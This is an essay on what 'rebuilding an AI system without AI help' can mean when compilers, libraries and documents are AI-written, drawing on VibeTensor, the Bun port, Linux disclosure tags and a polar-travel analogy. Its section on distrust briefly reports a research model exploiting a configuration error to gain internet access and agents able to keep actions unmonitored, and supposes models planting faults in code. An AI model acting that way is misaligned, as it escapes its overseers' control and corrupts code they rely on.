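# What counts as rebuilding an AI system without AI help when the tools and documents are AI-produced

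## What a rebuild test is and why AI-written tools complicate it

In a rebuild test, people reconstruct working software under stated limits on what they may use. When the software trains or serves an AI model, the obvious limit is a ban on help from AI. An AI company might run such a test to learn whether its engineers understand their systems well enough to restore them if its models became unavailable, or if the company stopped trusting code the models had written. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a test.

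The ban on AI help was easy to state when people wrote all the software. An organiser would switch off the chatbots and coding assistants, and everything left on the engineers' machines was human work. Now AI models have produced much of what is left.

In an invented example, a small team at an AI company has a trained language model, stored as a file of weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), and machines with GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The program that ran the model is lost, or the company no longer trusts it, so the team must write a new one. This program, the server, receives a user's text over the network and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs the tokens through the model to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. It must also group requests from many users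 to keep the GPUs busy, and store each conversation's intermediate results in memory to avoid recomputing them for every token. The team succeeds if the new server reproduces recorded answers to an agreed set of prompts at a speed users would tolerate.

### What the team would normally reach for

The server sits at the top of a stack, the layers of software on which engineers train and run a model. The bottom layer is a driver, which lets the operating system control the GPU. The next layer contains the kernels and numerical libraries that do the arithmetic. Above that is a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source package in which researchers commonly define and train models. The company's own training and serving code is at the top. To build any of these layers, engineers need a toolchain: the compiler, assembler, linker, build system and debugger that turn source code into running software.

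On an ordinary working day the team would use at least these six things:

- A compiler translates source code, in a language such as C++, into instructions that a processor can execute. Without one, the team would have to write those instructions by hand.
- A numerical library supplies ready-made routines for the model's arithmetic, above all the multiplication of large matrices.
- GPU kernels are small programs that run on the GPU itself, each doing one operation. One kernel might compute attention, the step in which the model weighs each token against the earlier ones. A competent engineer can write a correct kernel fairly quickly; a fast one takes close knowledge of how the chip moves data.
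- Code comments are notes inside the source code. The useful ones give the reason for a line that looks wrong or unnecessary.
- Design documents record the larger decisions, such as how the server groups requests, what it does when a GPU fails, and which alternatives the engineers rejected.
- Search, over the web and over the company's own files, leads from an error message or a function name to the page that explains it.

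The team runs the compiler, the library and the kernels, and it reads the comments, the documents and the search results. It can run a tool that nobody on the team understands, but a document helps only if someone on the team learns something from it.

### How much of this AI now writes

According to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. The count covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. In a footnote, the company acknowledges that its attribution has gaps and that the other lines include auto-generated code and other material that no person typed. A rebuild test therefore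 can't treat the remaining fifth as entirely human-written.

The 80% describes only new code, so the share of the whole codebase, which includes years of older work, may well be lower, though it would soon rise. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer adds as many lines in one quarter as in two years at the 2024 rate. Anthropic rightly warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but a team rebuilding the software would still have to deal with all of that code.

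Google's chief executive gave a similar figure in April 2026. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Pichai (2026) wrote that AI generates 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Both companies sell AI coding tools, and both figures are their own. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed an earlier claim that AI was then writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Fortune (2026) reported in January that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at between 70% and 90%. The same article cites an outside study in the journal *Science*, which classed about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub as AI-written. The study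 covers a much wider population than two AI developers, and an earlier date, so its lower figure does not refute the higher ones. The difference does suggest that AI has written the largest share of code at the companies that would most need a rebuild test.

Neither Anthropic nor Google breaks its figure down by layer. An 80% share could be mostly web pages and test scripts, with people still writing the kernels, or it could be spread evenly across the stack. The server team depends on a few components near the bottom of the stack, and it can't tell from a company-wide average how much of their code AI wrote.

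### VibeTensor, a stack that agents wrote

There is evidence that AI can write the lower layers. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning stack that the chip maker NVIDIA released as open source in January 2026. Coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands by themselves, produced it in about two months.

VibeTensor covers most of the software layers between a researcher's script and the GPU. Its top layer is a Python interface modelled on PyTorch's, with an experimental second interface for JavaScript. Below that, a C++ core defines tensors, the arrays of numbers that models operate on, and a dispatcher that picks the right routine for each operation and processor. An autograd engine works out how each weight should change during training. At the lowest layer, a subsystem built on CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, schedules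 work on the GPU and allocates its memory. The release also includes a separate suite of kernels. The agents that wrote VibeTensor relied on an existing driver, C++ compiler and CUDA toolchain, though agents elsewhere have since written a C compiler.

Xu and colleagues' component counts add up to about 202,000 non-blank lines for the release, excluding third-party code. The C++ and CUDA core has about 63,500 of these lines, the kernel suite 56,000 and the tests 54,000.

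In the paper, "fully generated" describes the code's provenance, meaning that agents proposed and applied the changes to the implementation. People supplied the requirements and priorities but did not review individual changes or run the validation commands. The agents compiled the code, ran the tests, compared the results of selected operations with PyTorch's, and kept changes that passed. Several agents also reviewed the code for missing cases and unsafe patterns. Because the tests came from the same agent-run process as the code, the comparison with PyTorch was the main check that did not originate with the agents.

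This method leaves particular kinds of fault. In one case, a kernel reused uninitialised GPU memory. The operation could pass a single comparison, but training went wrong only after many steps. Xu and colleagues also describe a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are each reasonable combine into a slow whole. Their example is a lock in the autograd engine that lets only one backward pass (the computation of those weight changes) run at a time. The lock prevents certain deadlocks but leaves fast kernels waiting for work. Xu and colleagues explain the lock in their paper, but an engineer who found it unexplained in a company's code would have to work out whether it was a safeguard or an accident, and might have no colleague who had ever known.

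The stack works. It trained three small models, an image classifier and two that process sequences, with training curves of the same general shape as PyTorch's, but it took between 1.7 and 6.2 times as long. Some isolated kernels were faster than PyTorch. One normalisation kernel ran 6.3 times as fast, and an attention kernel ran 1.54 times as fast in the forward direction of a training workload. That same attention kernel ran at only about two-thirds the speed of FlashAttention, an established implementation, on small batches in prefill, the stage at which a server reads the user's prompt. Our invented team would care about prefill more than about training.

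Xu and colleagues caution against production use, and their paper doesn't show that any company serves a commercial model on code produced this way. The speed gap is a weak reason to think that none will, because Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every four months, and VibeTensor is more than twice that old.

### When the models stop and the code stays

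AI models do become unavailable. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) records about an hour of errors on 24 February, and its *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) records almost two and a half hours on 25 February. Both incidents affected Claude Code as well as the chat service. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026) reports that a larger failure on 2 March left thousands of users without access. Anthropic first said that the fault was in its website and login system and that the API, which other programs use to call the model, was working, but it then found that some API functions were failing too. The main incident lasted about four hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), and separate errors on one model continued on and off into the early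 evening, UTC.

Stories about the effect on programmers spread quickly. Hindustan Times' *Founder says productivity across Silicon Valley dropped 90% during brief outage* relays a post by startup founder Yuchen Jin, who gave the 90% figure and said he had not typed a line of code in two months. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* describes the remark as a joke and quotes another user who rejected it. These are anecdotes, and nobody measured output during the February outages. A programmer who waited two hours for the service to return may still have been able to work without it.

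The outage shows that a model's past output can remain usable while the model itself is failing, though an outage of this length would not force anyone to rebuild a server. The code Claude had written for users the week before was still in their repositories during the outage and would still have compiled.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted longer and was voluntary. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage, reports that from 20 September the company halted training, evaluation, and inference with tools on its top models. Inference means running a trained model, and coding agents use inference with tools to edit files and execute commands. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11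 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause covered only the most capable models, so OpenAI's engineers could presumably still use weaker ones. Even so, the company had stopped using its best models while keeping whatever code they had already contributed.

The same events point to a second reason for rebuilding, which is distrust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The article does not say that any agent tampered with code. A company that did suspect tampering would still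 have to work out which parts of its stack the suspect model had written, even after switching the model off.

### Two meanings of "no AI"

The two situations call for different rules. In an outage, the team's compiler, library and kernels still work, whoever wrote them, so a test that banned the AI-written ones would prepare the team for a different emergency. "No AI" here means that no model is running during the rebuild. If the company instead distrusts what a model has written, copying an AI-written kernel into the new server would bring in the very code it distrusts. "No AI" then has to mean using nothing that a model ever made. Two intermediate versions allow AI-written tools but not documents, or documents but not tools. A team that switched off every model and typed each line of its server by hand, but built it on a numerical library that a model wrote the year before, would pass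 under the first meaning and fail under the second.

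## What "without AI help" can mean

An organiser who bans AI help has to write down what the ban covers. There are at least four ways to define a rebuild "without AI help":

- The live definition: no AI model produces output during the test in response to what the team does or asks.
- The origin definition: nothing that the team uses, whether code, a tool, a document or a piece of knowledge, came from an AI model.
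- The checking definition: the team uses nothing that came from an AI model unless a person has checked it.
- The situation definition: the team uses nothing that would be missing or distrusted in the reference situation, which is the real event the test stands for, such as an outage of AI services.

### The case for each, and where each goes wrong

The live definition, under which no model may produce anything during the test, is by far the easiest to enforce. The organiser switches off the models and watches the network, and doesn't need to research who wrote which file. But an engineer could ask a model for a complete server the evening before, save it, and copy it into place once the test starts. The team would meet the definition even though a model wrote the whole server. A rule against material prepared for the test would prevent this, but it wouldn't cover a server that a model wrote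 months ago and that is already in the company's ordinary repository.

Under the origin definition, a rebuild passes only if nothing in it, including the builders' knowledge, came from a model. This matters to a company that suspects its models of planting faults, because any AI-written file left in place might contain one. The organiser also doesn't have to judge how good anyone's review was. But the definition excludes capable people who have learned from a model. An engineer who asked a model last year how the attention step works, and can now write the kernel from memory, is disqualified even though she is the kind of person the company hoped to find. She can't unlearn what the model taught her, and in a few years the same rule might disqualify most of her profession.

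Engineers normally come to trust a component by inspecting and testing it, whoever made it, and the checking definition fits that practice. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the software security company Trail of Bits, recommends treating a model's output like the work of a junior developer seeing the codebase for the first time, which means reviewing it thoroughly and never merging it without tests. If the review is good enough, the origin of the code may no longer matter. But the definition would also allow a model to write the server during the test, as long as an engineer read and approved each line. Google describes its ordinary work in roughly this way, with AI generating most new code and engineers approving it, so the definition would count everyday AI-assisted programming as work without AI help.

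"Checked" can also mean different things. The essay's author wrote Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one repository to another. When it crashed for a user, the user asked Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and submitted a rewrite. The author, who had written the function months earlier, found the explanation plausible, and the rewrite did stop the crash. Then he noticed that the tool's output was empty and its unit tests were failing. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a file system that ignores the difference. A reviewer who had only read the explanation and confirmed that the crash was gone could have called the rewrite checked.

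The situation definition takes away only what the real event would take away, so it can cover both an outage and a loss of trust, with different rules for each. It works less well for an emergency that would leave some AI running. Suppose a company's coding agents run on a supplier's servers, and the test simulates a failure of those servers. If every laptop also has a small local model that would keep working, the definition allows the team to consult it throughout the test. The company would learn something useful, but it could hardly call the result a rebuild without AI help.

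### Six hard cases

The definitions agree on easy cases, such as a chatbot writing the server unsupervised. The table applies them to six harder cases. The situation definition has two columns because applying it requires specifying a situation. In the outage, no model runs anywhere, but the company still trusts what its models wrote earlier. Under distrust, the company has switched its models off and trusts nothing they wrote.

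| Does this count as AI help? | Live definition | Origin definition | Checking definition | Situation definition: outage | Situation definition: distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes a single line as the engineer types | Yes | Yes | No, if she reads the line before accepting it | Yes | Yes |
| A manual page that AI wrote before the test | No | Yes | Yes, until a person checks it | No | Yes |
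| A compiler that AI wrote before the test | No | Yes | Yes, until a person checks it | No | Yes |
| A human-written library that an AI reviewed | No | Only the changes that the AI contributed | Only AI changes that nobody checked | No | Only the changes that the AI contributed |
| An engineer who learned the system last year by asking a model | No | Yes | Yes, for anything she never verified | No | No, but the team should verify what she learned |
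| A colleague who asks a model during the test and passes on the answer | Yes | Yes | No, if someone checks the answer | Yes | Yes |

There is reason to ban even AI autocomplete, because a single suggested line can contain the one thing an engineer doesn't know, such as the right order of arguments for a GPU call, and a few hundred accepted lines make a program. Older autocomplete tools that look up names in a list are not AI models, and all four definitions allow them.

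The reviewed library is hard to classify because an AI reviewer that only approves code writes none of it, while one that proposes a fix has written part of the library once somebody accepts the fix. A company that distrusts its models can keep using the human-written lines, but it should not count the AI's approval as evidence that they are correct, since a bad reviewer can let through a fault that somebody else wrote.

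Whether the colleague's help counts as AI help depends on when she asked the model. If she asks it during the test, she is passing on live assistance, and a rule that allowed this would be easy to evade by phoning someone with access to a model. If she asked it last month, she is in the same position as the engineer who learned the system last year.

The compiler case again shows the weakness of the checking definition. Hardly anyone will read a whole compiler line by line, so in practice "a person checked it" means a person ran tests on it. Those tests may well be the same ones the model used while writing the compiler.

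### Programs have always written programs

Programmers may object to the whole exercise, and especially to the origin definition, because they have always relied on programs that write programs. A compiler writes the machine instructions for a C program, and few people ever read them, yet nobody says the programmer had help. Trail of Bits reports that people at an AI engineering conference in 2025 made a similar argument. They compared the arrival of language models with the rise of C about forty years ago, when some assembly programmers resisted C because it gave them less control.

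The usual reply is that compilers are deterministic and models are not. The blog post *Nondeterminism's not the problem* gives the standard definition, that a function is deterministic when its output depends only on its input. Another post, *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025), argues that the same program, compiled with the same settings, should produce the same result every time, apart from a few deliberate exceptions. It adds that compilers run so often that their failure rate has to be well below one in a billion, and that language models have no apparent way to reach that rate. Trail of Bits gives equal weight to repeatability and to preserving a program's meaning. A compiler may rearrange the work but must not change what the program does, whereas a model given the same request twice may well produce two programs that behave differently.

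This is a good reason not to use a running model as a compiler, though determinism may be the wrong part of it to stress. An operator can make a model much more repeatable by having it always choose the most probable token, but repeatable output can still be wrong, as Trail of Bits' own example shows. The author asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a tiny C function, which adds one to an integer, into Python. All three returned the same code, which subtly changed the function's meaning. In C, the result is undefined if the number grows too large for its type, while Python returns a larger number. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* also rejects the comparison between models and compilers, but its author refuses to blame nondeterminism for the models' mistakes.

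The reply can also be applied to a compiler that a model wrote last year. Any randomness in the writing ended when the model saved the files, and the company now has an ordinary program. Like a human-written compiler, it gives the same output for the same input unless its code contains a random element, and it may have bugs that change the meaning of the programs it compiles. Testers look for those bugs in the same way in both kinds of compiler.

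The other complaints in *AI Won't Eat Compilers* don't apply to the saved compiler either. One is that models are slow and expensive, but the saved compiler runs on a laptop without a model. Another is that nobody can find out why a model made a particular choice, but an engineer can step through each stage of the saved compiler in a debugger, even if the code is unpleasant to read.

Human programmers are nondeterministic too and would not write the same compiler twice, so an objection to nondeterminism in the process that produced the compiler is not specific to AI. The post describes both people and AI as unreliable at exact repetition. Human authorship did not make the first compilers dependable either. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* describes source code as a "repository of determinism", the level at which programmers could state what they wanted and leave the machine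 instructions to the compiler, and adds that this arrangement was shaky at first because early compilers were less reliable. Programmers presumably came to trust compilers through long use and testing, and they could come to trust an AI-written compiler in the same way.

Determinism therefore distinguishes a running model from a compiler, whether a person or an AI wrote the compiler. An AI-written compiler differs from a human-written one in its history. Perhaps no person has ever understood it, as may be true of parts of VibeTensor, whose developers did not review the agents' individual changes. The model that wrote it may also have planted a fault. A company waiting out an outage can postpone these worries until the models come back, but not if it has stopped trusting the models.

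The objection does work against one form of the origin definition, which bans AI-written tools simply because a program wrote them. That reason would also ban the output of every compiler. The ban needs a reason specific to AI, and distrust of AI can be one.

### The road to the South Pole

Polar travellers have also argued about whether help counts when nobody present gives it. In late 2018 Colin O'Brady, an American athlete, skied alone across Antarctica, hauling his supplies on a sled. He covered 932 miles in 54 days and claimed the first solo, unsupported and unassisted crossing. He passed the heated research station at the South Pole without going inside because he believed the rules forbade him to accept anything there.

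Teasdale (2020) reported in *His tale of crossing Antarctica was riveting. But how much was fiction?* that O'Brady had followed a prepared road for the final 366 miles, almost two-fifths of the distance. The road, called the South Pole Traverse, is used to haul supplies to the station. Crews smooth its surface, fill in the crevasses and mark it with flags every 400 metres or less. Eric Philips, a polar guide who had crossed the road many times but never followed it, told Teasdale that it more than doubles a skier's speed and removes the need to navigate. Nobody gave O'Brady anything along the way, so any help he had came from the road.

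Whether O'Brady's use of the road counted as help depended on whose definitions applied. AdventureStats, a website that published polar definitions in 2007, treats the use of vehicle tracks as support. O'Brady relied on the definitions of Antarctic Logistics and Expeditions (ALE), the company that organised his trip. ALE defined an unsupported journey as one that starts with all its supplies and receives no outside help, and an unassisted journey as one that uses no kites or other external power. In *Request for Retraction*, a letter to National Geographic's editor, O'Brady (2020) argued that skiing on the road met ALE's definition of "unassisted" and that he had announced his route beforehand.

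The letter also quotes Louis Rudd, a British army captain who skied the same route at the same time. Rudd found the road rutted and mostly buried in soft snow, said the firmer snow beside it was often better, and thought he would have taken the same course without the flags. His account casts some doubt on the idea that the road doubled anyone's speed. It is weaker support for the claim that the road was no help, since Rudd chose that route for safety and described its crevasse risk as "well understood and mitigated".

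Even the terms were used inconsistently. The Norwegian Børge Ousland crossed Antarctica alone in 1997, covering over twice O'Brady's distance and sometimes using a small kite. Under ALE's definitions, his journey was unsupported but assisted. Agnew, in *Colin O’Brady’s solo crossing of Antarctic is first unsupported*, used the terms the other way round and called Ousland's crossing the first solo "unassisted" crossing.

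Philips responded with the Polar Expeditions Classification Scheme, or PECS. His proposal, on the website Explorersweb, treats roads as aid because they reduce or remove the burdens of rough ice, crevasses and navigation. It labels O'Brady's journey a "Solo Ski Crossing of Antarctica", without the word "unsupported". PECS's *A to Z Definitions* drops the term "unassisted". An unsupported skier may not use a road, vehicle track or marked route, or travel within two kilometres of one, except for short stretches such as a crossing or the approach to a base. That rule would also cover Rudd's firmer snow beside the road. Guinness World Records now uses PECS to assess polar claims, according to the mountaineering magazine bergundsteigen.

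Under PECS, satellite phones, weather forecasts, advisers on standby and guides don't count as support by themselves. PECS notes that many expeditions can't get permission to set out without several means of communication. If every expedition has a phone, no expedition gains an advantage from it, whereas the road gives its users an advantage over skiers on other routes. This reasoning is inferred from the rules, as PECS doesn't state it. It would explain why PECS accepts a phone call to an expert but not a line of flags.

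Timing also matters, because the test in PECS's *Aid* is whether a journey will benefit from help between its start and end points. O'Brady trained with Dixie Dansercoer, an experienced Belgian guide, before he left. Under that rule the training doesn't count, although he must have used it every day. The road does count, even though construction crews established it in 2006, long before he arrived, because he used the road itself during the journey.

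An AI-written compiler is more like a road on an expedition's route than a phone call for advice. It existed before the rebuild began, and nobody is advising the team, but it still helps them get further. An engineer who learned the system from a model is like a skier who had a good coach. But PECS ranks expeditions against one another, so its natural baseline is what other expeditions had. A rebuild test has no rival expeditions to compare against, so its baseline has to come from somewhere else.

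### Why help needs a baseline

The situation definition takes its baseline from the emergency that the company is worried about. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Something helps a team only if the team does better with it than it would have done without it.
2. How much better depends on what else the team would have had.
3. A rebuild test is meant to predict how the team would do in some situation other than the test.
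4. The prediction goes wrong if the team has something in the test that it would lack in that situation, or lacks something that it would have.
5. The test should therefore take away what would be missing or distrusted in that situation, and leave the rest.

The compiler illustrates the first two premises. If an equally good human-written compiler is installed on the same machine, the AI-written one has helped the team very little, because the engineers could switch in a few minutes. If it is the only compiler for the company's chips, the rebuild may be impossible without it. Someone awarding a prize could fairly expect the team to disclose its use of the AI-written compiler in both cases, because that use affects how much credit the team deserves. Predictions about what the team can do should depend on whether it could switch.

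The fourth premise applies to tests that are too harsh as well as tests that are too generous, though people tend to remember only one of these problems. An overly generous test can give a company false confidence. An overly harsh one can also mislead, because the team may spend all its time replacing a compiler that would have kept working during an outage.

The table of hard cases gives the argument some support. The live definition matches the outage column in every row, and the origin definition matches the distrust column in every row except the one about the engineer who learned from a model. People who argue for either definition seem to have an unstated emergency in mind. People who argue for the checking definition probably do too, one in which a company fears honest mistakes that a careful reviewer would catch.

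A valid objection to the situation definition is that a tester could choose a convenient situation. A company that knows nobody understands its AI-written libraries could declare that its test represents a two-hour outage, leave the libraries in place, and announce a pass. The polar case shows how this happens. O'Brady's definitions came from ALE, which was also selling him the trip, and Teasdale notes that safer and simpler routes are cheaper for such a company to support. But the other definitions don't remove the temptation. A company that adopts the live definition makes the same convenient choice without having to mention an outage. Under the situation definition, the choice is at least written down, so an outsider can object that it is too easy.

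The company can also commit to a situation before the test, or let someone with no stake in the result pick it. PECS came out after O'Brady had finished, and much of the bitterness came from judging his journey by rules written later. Philips himself had emailed O'Brady three days after the finish to congratulate him, according to O'Brady, and had called the existing labels "hopelessly inadequate". With these measures in place, a company could still test only for mild emergencies year after year, but it couldn't honestly claim to have prepared for severe ones.

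The other, more fundamental objection is that a company may just want to know whether its engineers understand their own system, rather than prepare for a particular emergency. That test doesn't seem to need a specific situation. The organiser would take everything away and see what the engineers can do.

The organiser can't take everything away, though. The engineers need a machine, a way to enter code and probably a manual for the chip, because even an expert doesn't memorise every instruction. Which tools and documents to allow depends on what the exercise tests, just as a mathematics examiner's decision to allow calculators depends on whether the exam is about arithmetic or calculus. An organiser who wants to know whether engineers understand the server's design can leave them an AI-written compiler, but not an AI-written document that explains the design. Researchers who compare people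 working with AI against a no-AI group face a similar problem, because they also have to choose a baseline for "no AI".

The objection requires a wider definition, because the reference situation can't always be an event that the company expects. In a test of knowledge, it is an imagined situation in which engineers have ordinary equipment but nothing that substitutes for their own understanding. With this change, the situation definition still seems the best of the four, although it leaves the organiser with more to decide than the others do.

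### Four versions of the test

If every company wrote its own list of permitted items, nobody could compare the results, so a small set of standard versions is more practical. Two questions are enough to define the set: whether the team may use tools and code that AI produced before the test, and whether it may read documents that AI wrote before the test. These are separate because a team can run a tool it doesn't understand.

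| | The team may read AI-written documents | The team may not read AI-written documents |
|---|---|---|
| The team may use AI-produced tools and code | Models-off version | Tool-permitted version |
| The team may not use AI-produced tools or code | Documentation-permitted version | Strict version |

None of the four allows live AI assistance. The situation definition alone would not guarantee this, as the example of the small model on the laptop showed. But an outage of every model, a loss of trust in them, and a test of what the engineers themselves know all rule out consulting one. A company can rehearse losing one supplier while still using another supplier's models, but it should describe the exercise as a change of supplier.

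The models-off version is the same as the live definition. The strict version suits a company that no longer trusts anything its models made. The two mixed versions each take away only one kind of AI-produced material, though a real emergency might take away both. In the tool-permitted version, the engineers have working compilers and libraries, but no AI-written explanation of how the system fits together. The documentation-permitted version gives them those explanations but no AI-written code.

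Some items need explicit rules before they can be placed in the grid. Comments count as documents even though they sit inside source files, and source code counts as code even if the team only reads it. An AI-written library still counts as AI-produced after a person reviews it, because otherwise a company could clear its whole codebase by declaring it checked. A human-written library remains available in all four versions after an AI reviews it, but any changes the AI made count as AI-produced code.

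No version excludes what the engineers learned from a model before the test. Organisers can't remove that knowledge the way they can remove files, and engineers who learned that way would still be available in a real emergency. Even the strict version is therefore less demanding than the origin definition.

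## Telling which parts of a software stack were produced by AI

For every version of the test except models-off, the organiser has to find out beforehand which code, tools or documents AI models made. Whether even a single line of code counts as AI-made can depend on who composed it, who typed it and who read it.

### Degrees of AI authorship

Suppose the invented team's server stores each conversation's intermediate results in blocks of memory that hold 16 tokens each. One line of the program has to calculate how many blocks a conversation needs, rounding up. In Python it could read `blocks = (tokens + 15) // 16`, where `//` divides and drops the remainder. A line for this job might have entered the repository in any of these ways:

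- Suggested and retyped: an engineer asks a model how to round up a division, sees `(tokens + 15) // 16` in the answer, and types the line herself.
- Generated and edited: a model writes `blocks = tokens // 16 + 1`. The engineer notices that a conversation of exactly 16 tokens would get two blocks when it needs one, and corrects the line.
- Generated and reviewed: a model writes the correct line. The engineer works through it with 16 and 17 tokens and accepts it unchanged.
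- Generated and unread: an agent writes `blocks = tokens // 16 + 1` and merges it when the tests pass. None of the tests happens to use a multiple of 16.
- Translated from human code: years ago a person wrote `int blocks = (tokens + 15) / 16;` in C++, and a model converts it to Python. The model has to change the slash to a double slash, because a single slash in Python would give a fraction.

Four of the five routes produce the same line, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the file. The faulty line doesn't show that an agent wrote it, because people make that mistake too.

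Programmers haven't settled where in this range AI authorship begins. In *Documentation*, a message to the mailing list for the kernel (core) of the Linux operating system, Burkov (2026) lists seven levels of AI help and asks which of them contributors should disclose. The first is a patch, or proposed change, that a model wrote in one go, and the second is a patch that a model wrote and a person reviewed line by line. In the next four, the programmer writes the patch but uses a model to explore designs, find a bug, review the result or research the surrounding code. The lowest level is learning something from the AI summary above Google's search results. Burkov discloses only the top two levels. He argues that disclosing the middle ones would label nearly every patch and make the label meaningless.

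A rebuild test can use nearly the same boundary. Code is AI-produced if a model composed its text, even if a person later retyped it. If the model only helped an engineer understand the problem, the code she then writes is her own. Edited code is harder to classify, and the simplest rule is to treat it as AI-produced except for lines that the version history shows a person wrote. Organisers will not catch an engineer who retypes AI-produced code, which hardly matters for one line but would matter for a GPU kernel.

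### The port of Bun

Since that line was translated, AI has translated a whole program, Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and is what Anthropic's Claude Code is built on. Bun's creator, Sumner, wrote the first version alone in a year, in a language called Zig, without help from language models. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its unreleased models for much of the job.

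He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Claude also went through the program's data structures and proposed a lifetime for each field, meaning how long the memory that field refers to must stay valid. After a trial on three files, instances of Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the fixes. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

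At first the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 instances of Claude divided among themselves. Bun's tests then became the main check. People had written them in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run against either version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms. Sumner read the agents' output and, when he found a problem, changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

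The whole port would count as AI-produced under a rule based on lines, because Claude wrote the Rust. Most of it would count as human-produced under a rule based on design, since Sumner asked for a translation that kept Bun's architecture and behaviour. (Some of the Zig may have had AI help too, as only the first version clearly predates such help.) The port would fail a rule based on human review. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 35 days to read them.

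One of the bugs that Claude's reviewers caught shows why the design rule, despite some appeal, is inadequate for a company that distrusts its models. The translated code passed a pipe, a channel between two programs, to a library that takes a moment to finish closing it. Rust automatically frees an object when the block of code that owns it ends, so the pipe's memory would have been freed before the library had finished with it, and the library would then have freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. In Zig, the programmer decides when to free memory, so the fault came from the translation, not the human design. A translator that can introduce such a fault by accident could presumably also do so on purpose.

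The port therefore counts as AI-produced code for the rebuild test. The human-written Zig version is still useful, because anyone who knows it can find their way around the Rust port, and a team that isn't allowed to use the port can use the Zig version instead. Users of the agent-written VibeTensor have no human-written version to go back to.

### What the records leave out

AI-produced work is unusually easy to identify in Bun's history because much of it was done on branches (parallel lines of development) with "claude" in their names. Most projects rely on a trailer, a line at the end of the message for each commit (a saved set of changes). The Linux kernel adopted one in early 2026, when its documentation asked contributors who had used AI to add `Assisted-by:` followed by the tool's name and the model version.

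The model's name was the first part dropped from the `Assisted-by` line. In July, Corbet (2026, *coding-assistants*) circulated a proposal to shorten the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`, on the grounds that the names gave AI companies free advertising and were of little use to reviewers. A later version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, uses the short form. Reviewers may not have missed the name, but a company that has lost trust in a particular model would want it. Some contributors also can't supply the name because, as Theodore Ts'o pointed out (quoted in Carvalho Chehab 2026, *Documentation*), they use unreleased models whose names aren't public. Engineers at an AI company are often in that position, as Sumner was.

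Many contributors left the line out. The news site LWN counted 18,533 changesets in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, of which 1,884, about 10%, carried the tag, according to Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. The first figure counts changesets and the second counts contributors, some of whom might use a model only to review patches and reasonably add no tag, so the share of AI-written changes could be anywhere in a wide range. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it. Corbet mentions that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. The agents were unreliable too. In a test that Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers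 Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes, one agent without special instructions used its own tag and another added none.

On 8 October 2026, senior kernel developers agreed at a meeting to drop the tag. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The current online version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag, though a person must still review all AI-generated code and take responsibility for it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether a defect came from a model. That seems right for anyone who has only the source code and its history, although a patient investigator could search the mailing list's archive.

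A candid contributor can disclose much more in a cover letter than in a tag. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, wrote in the description of one recent series that Claude Code had written the code and test programs, done the review and drafted the text under his direction. Linuxstans reports that he also used language models to understand a reported bug because the surrounding code was too obscure for him to follow. The investigation turned up three more bugs, all dating from 2013. An organiser therefore can't assume that anyone understands a file just because a human wrote it.

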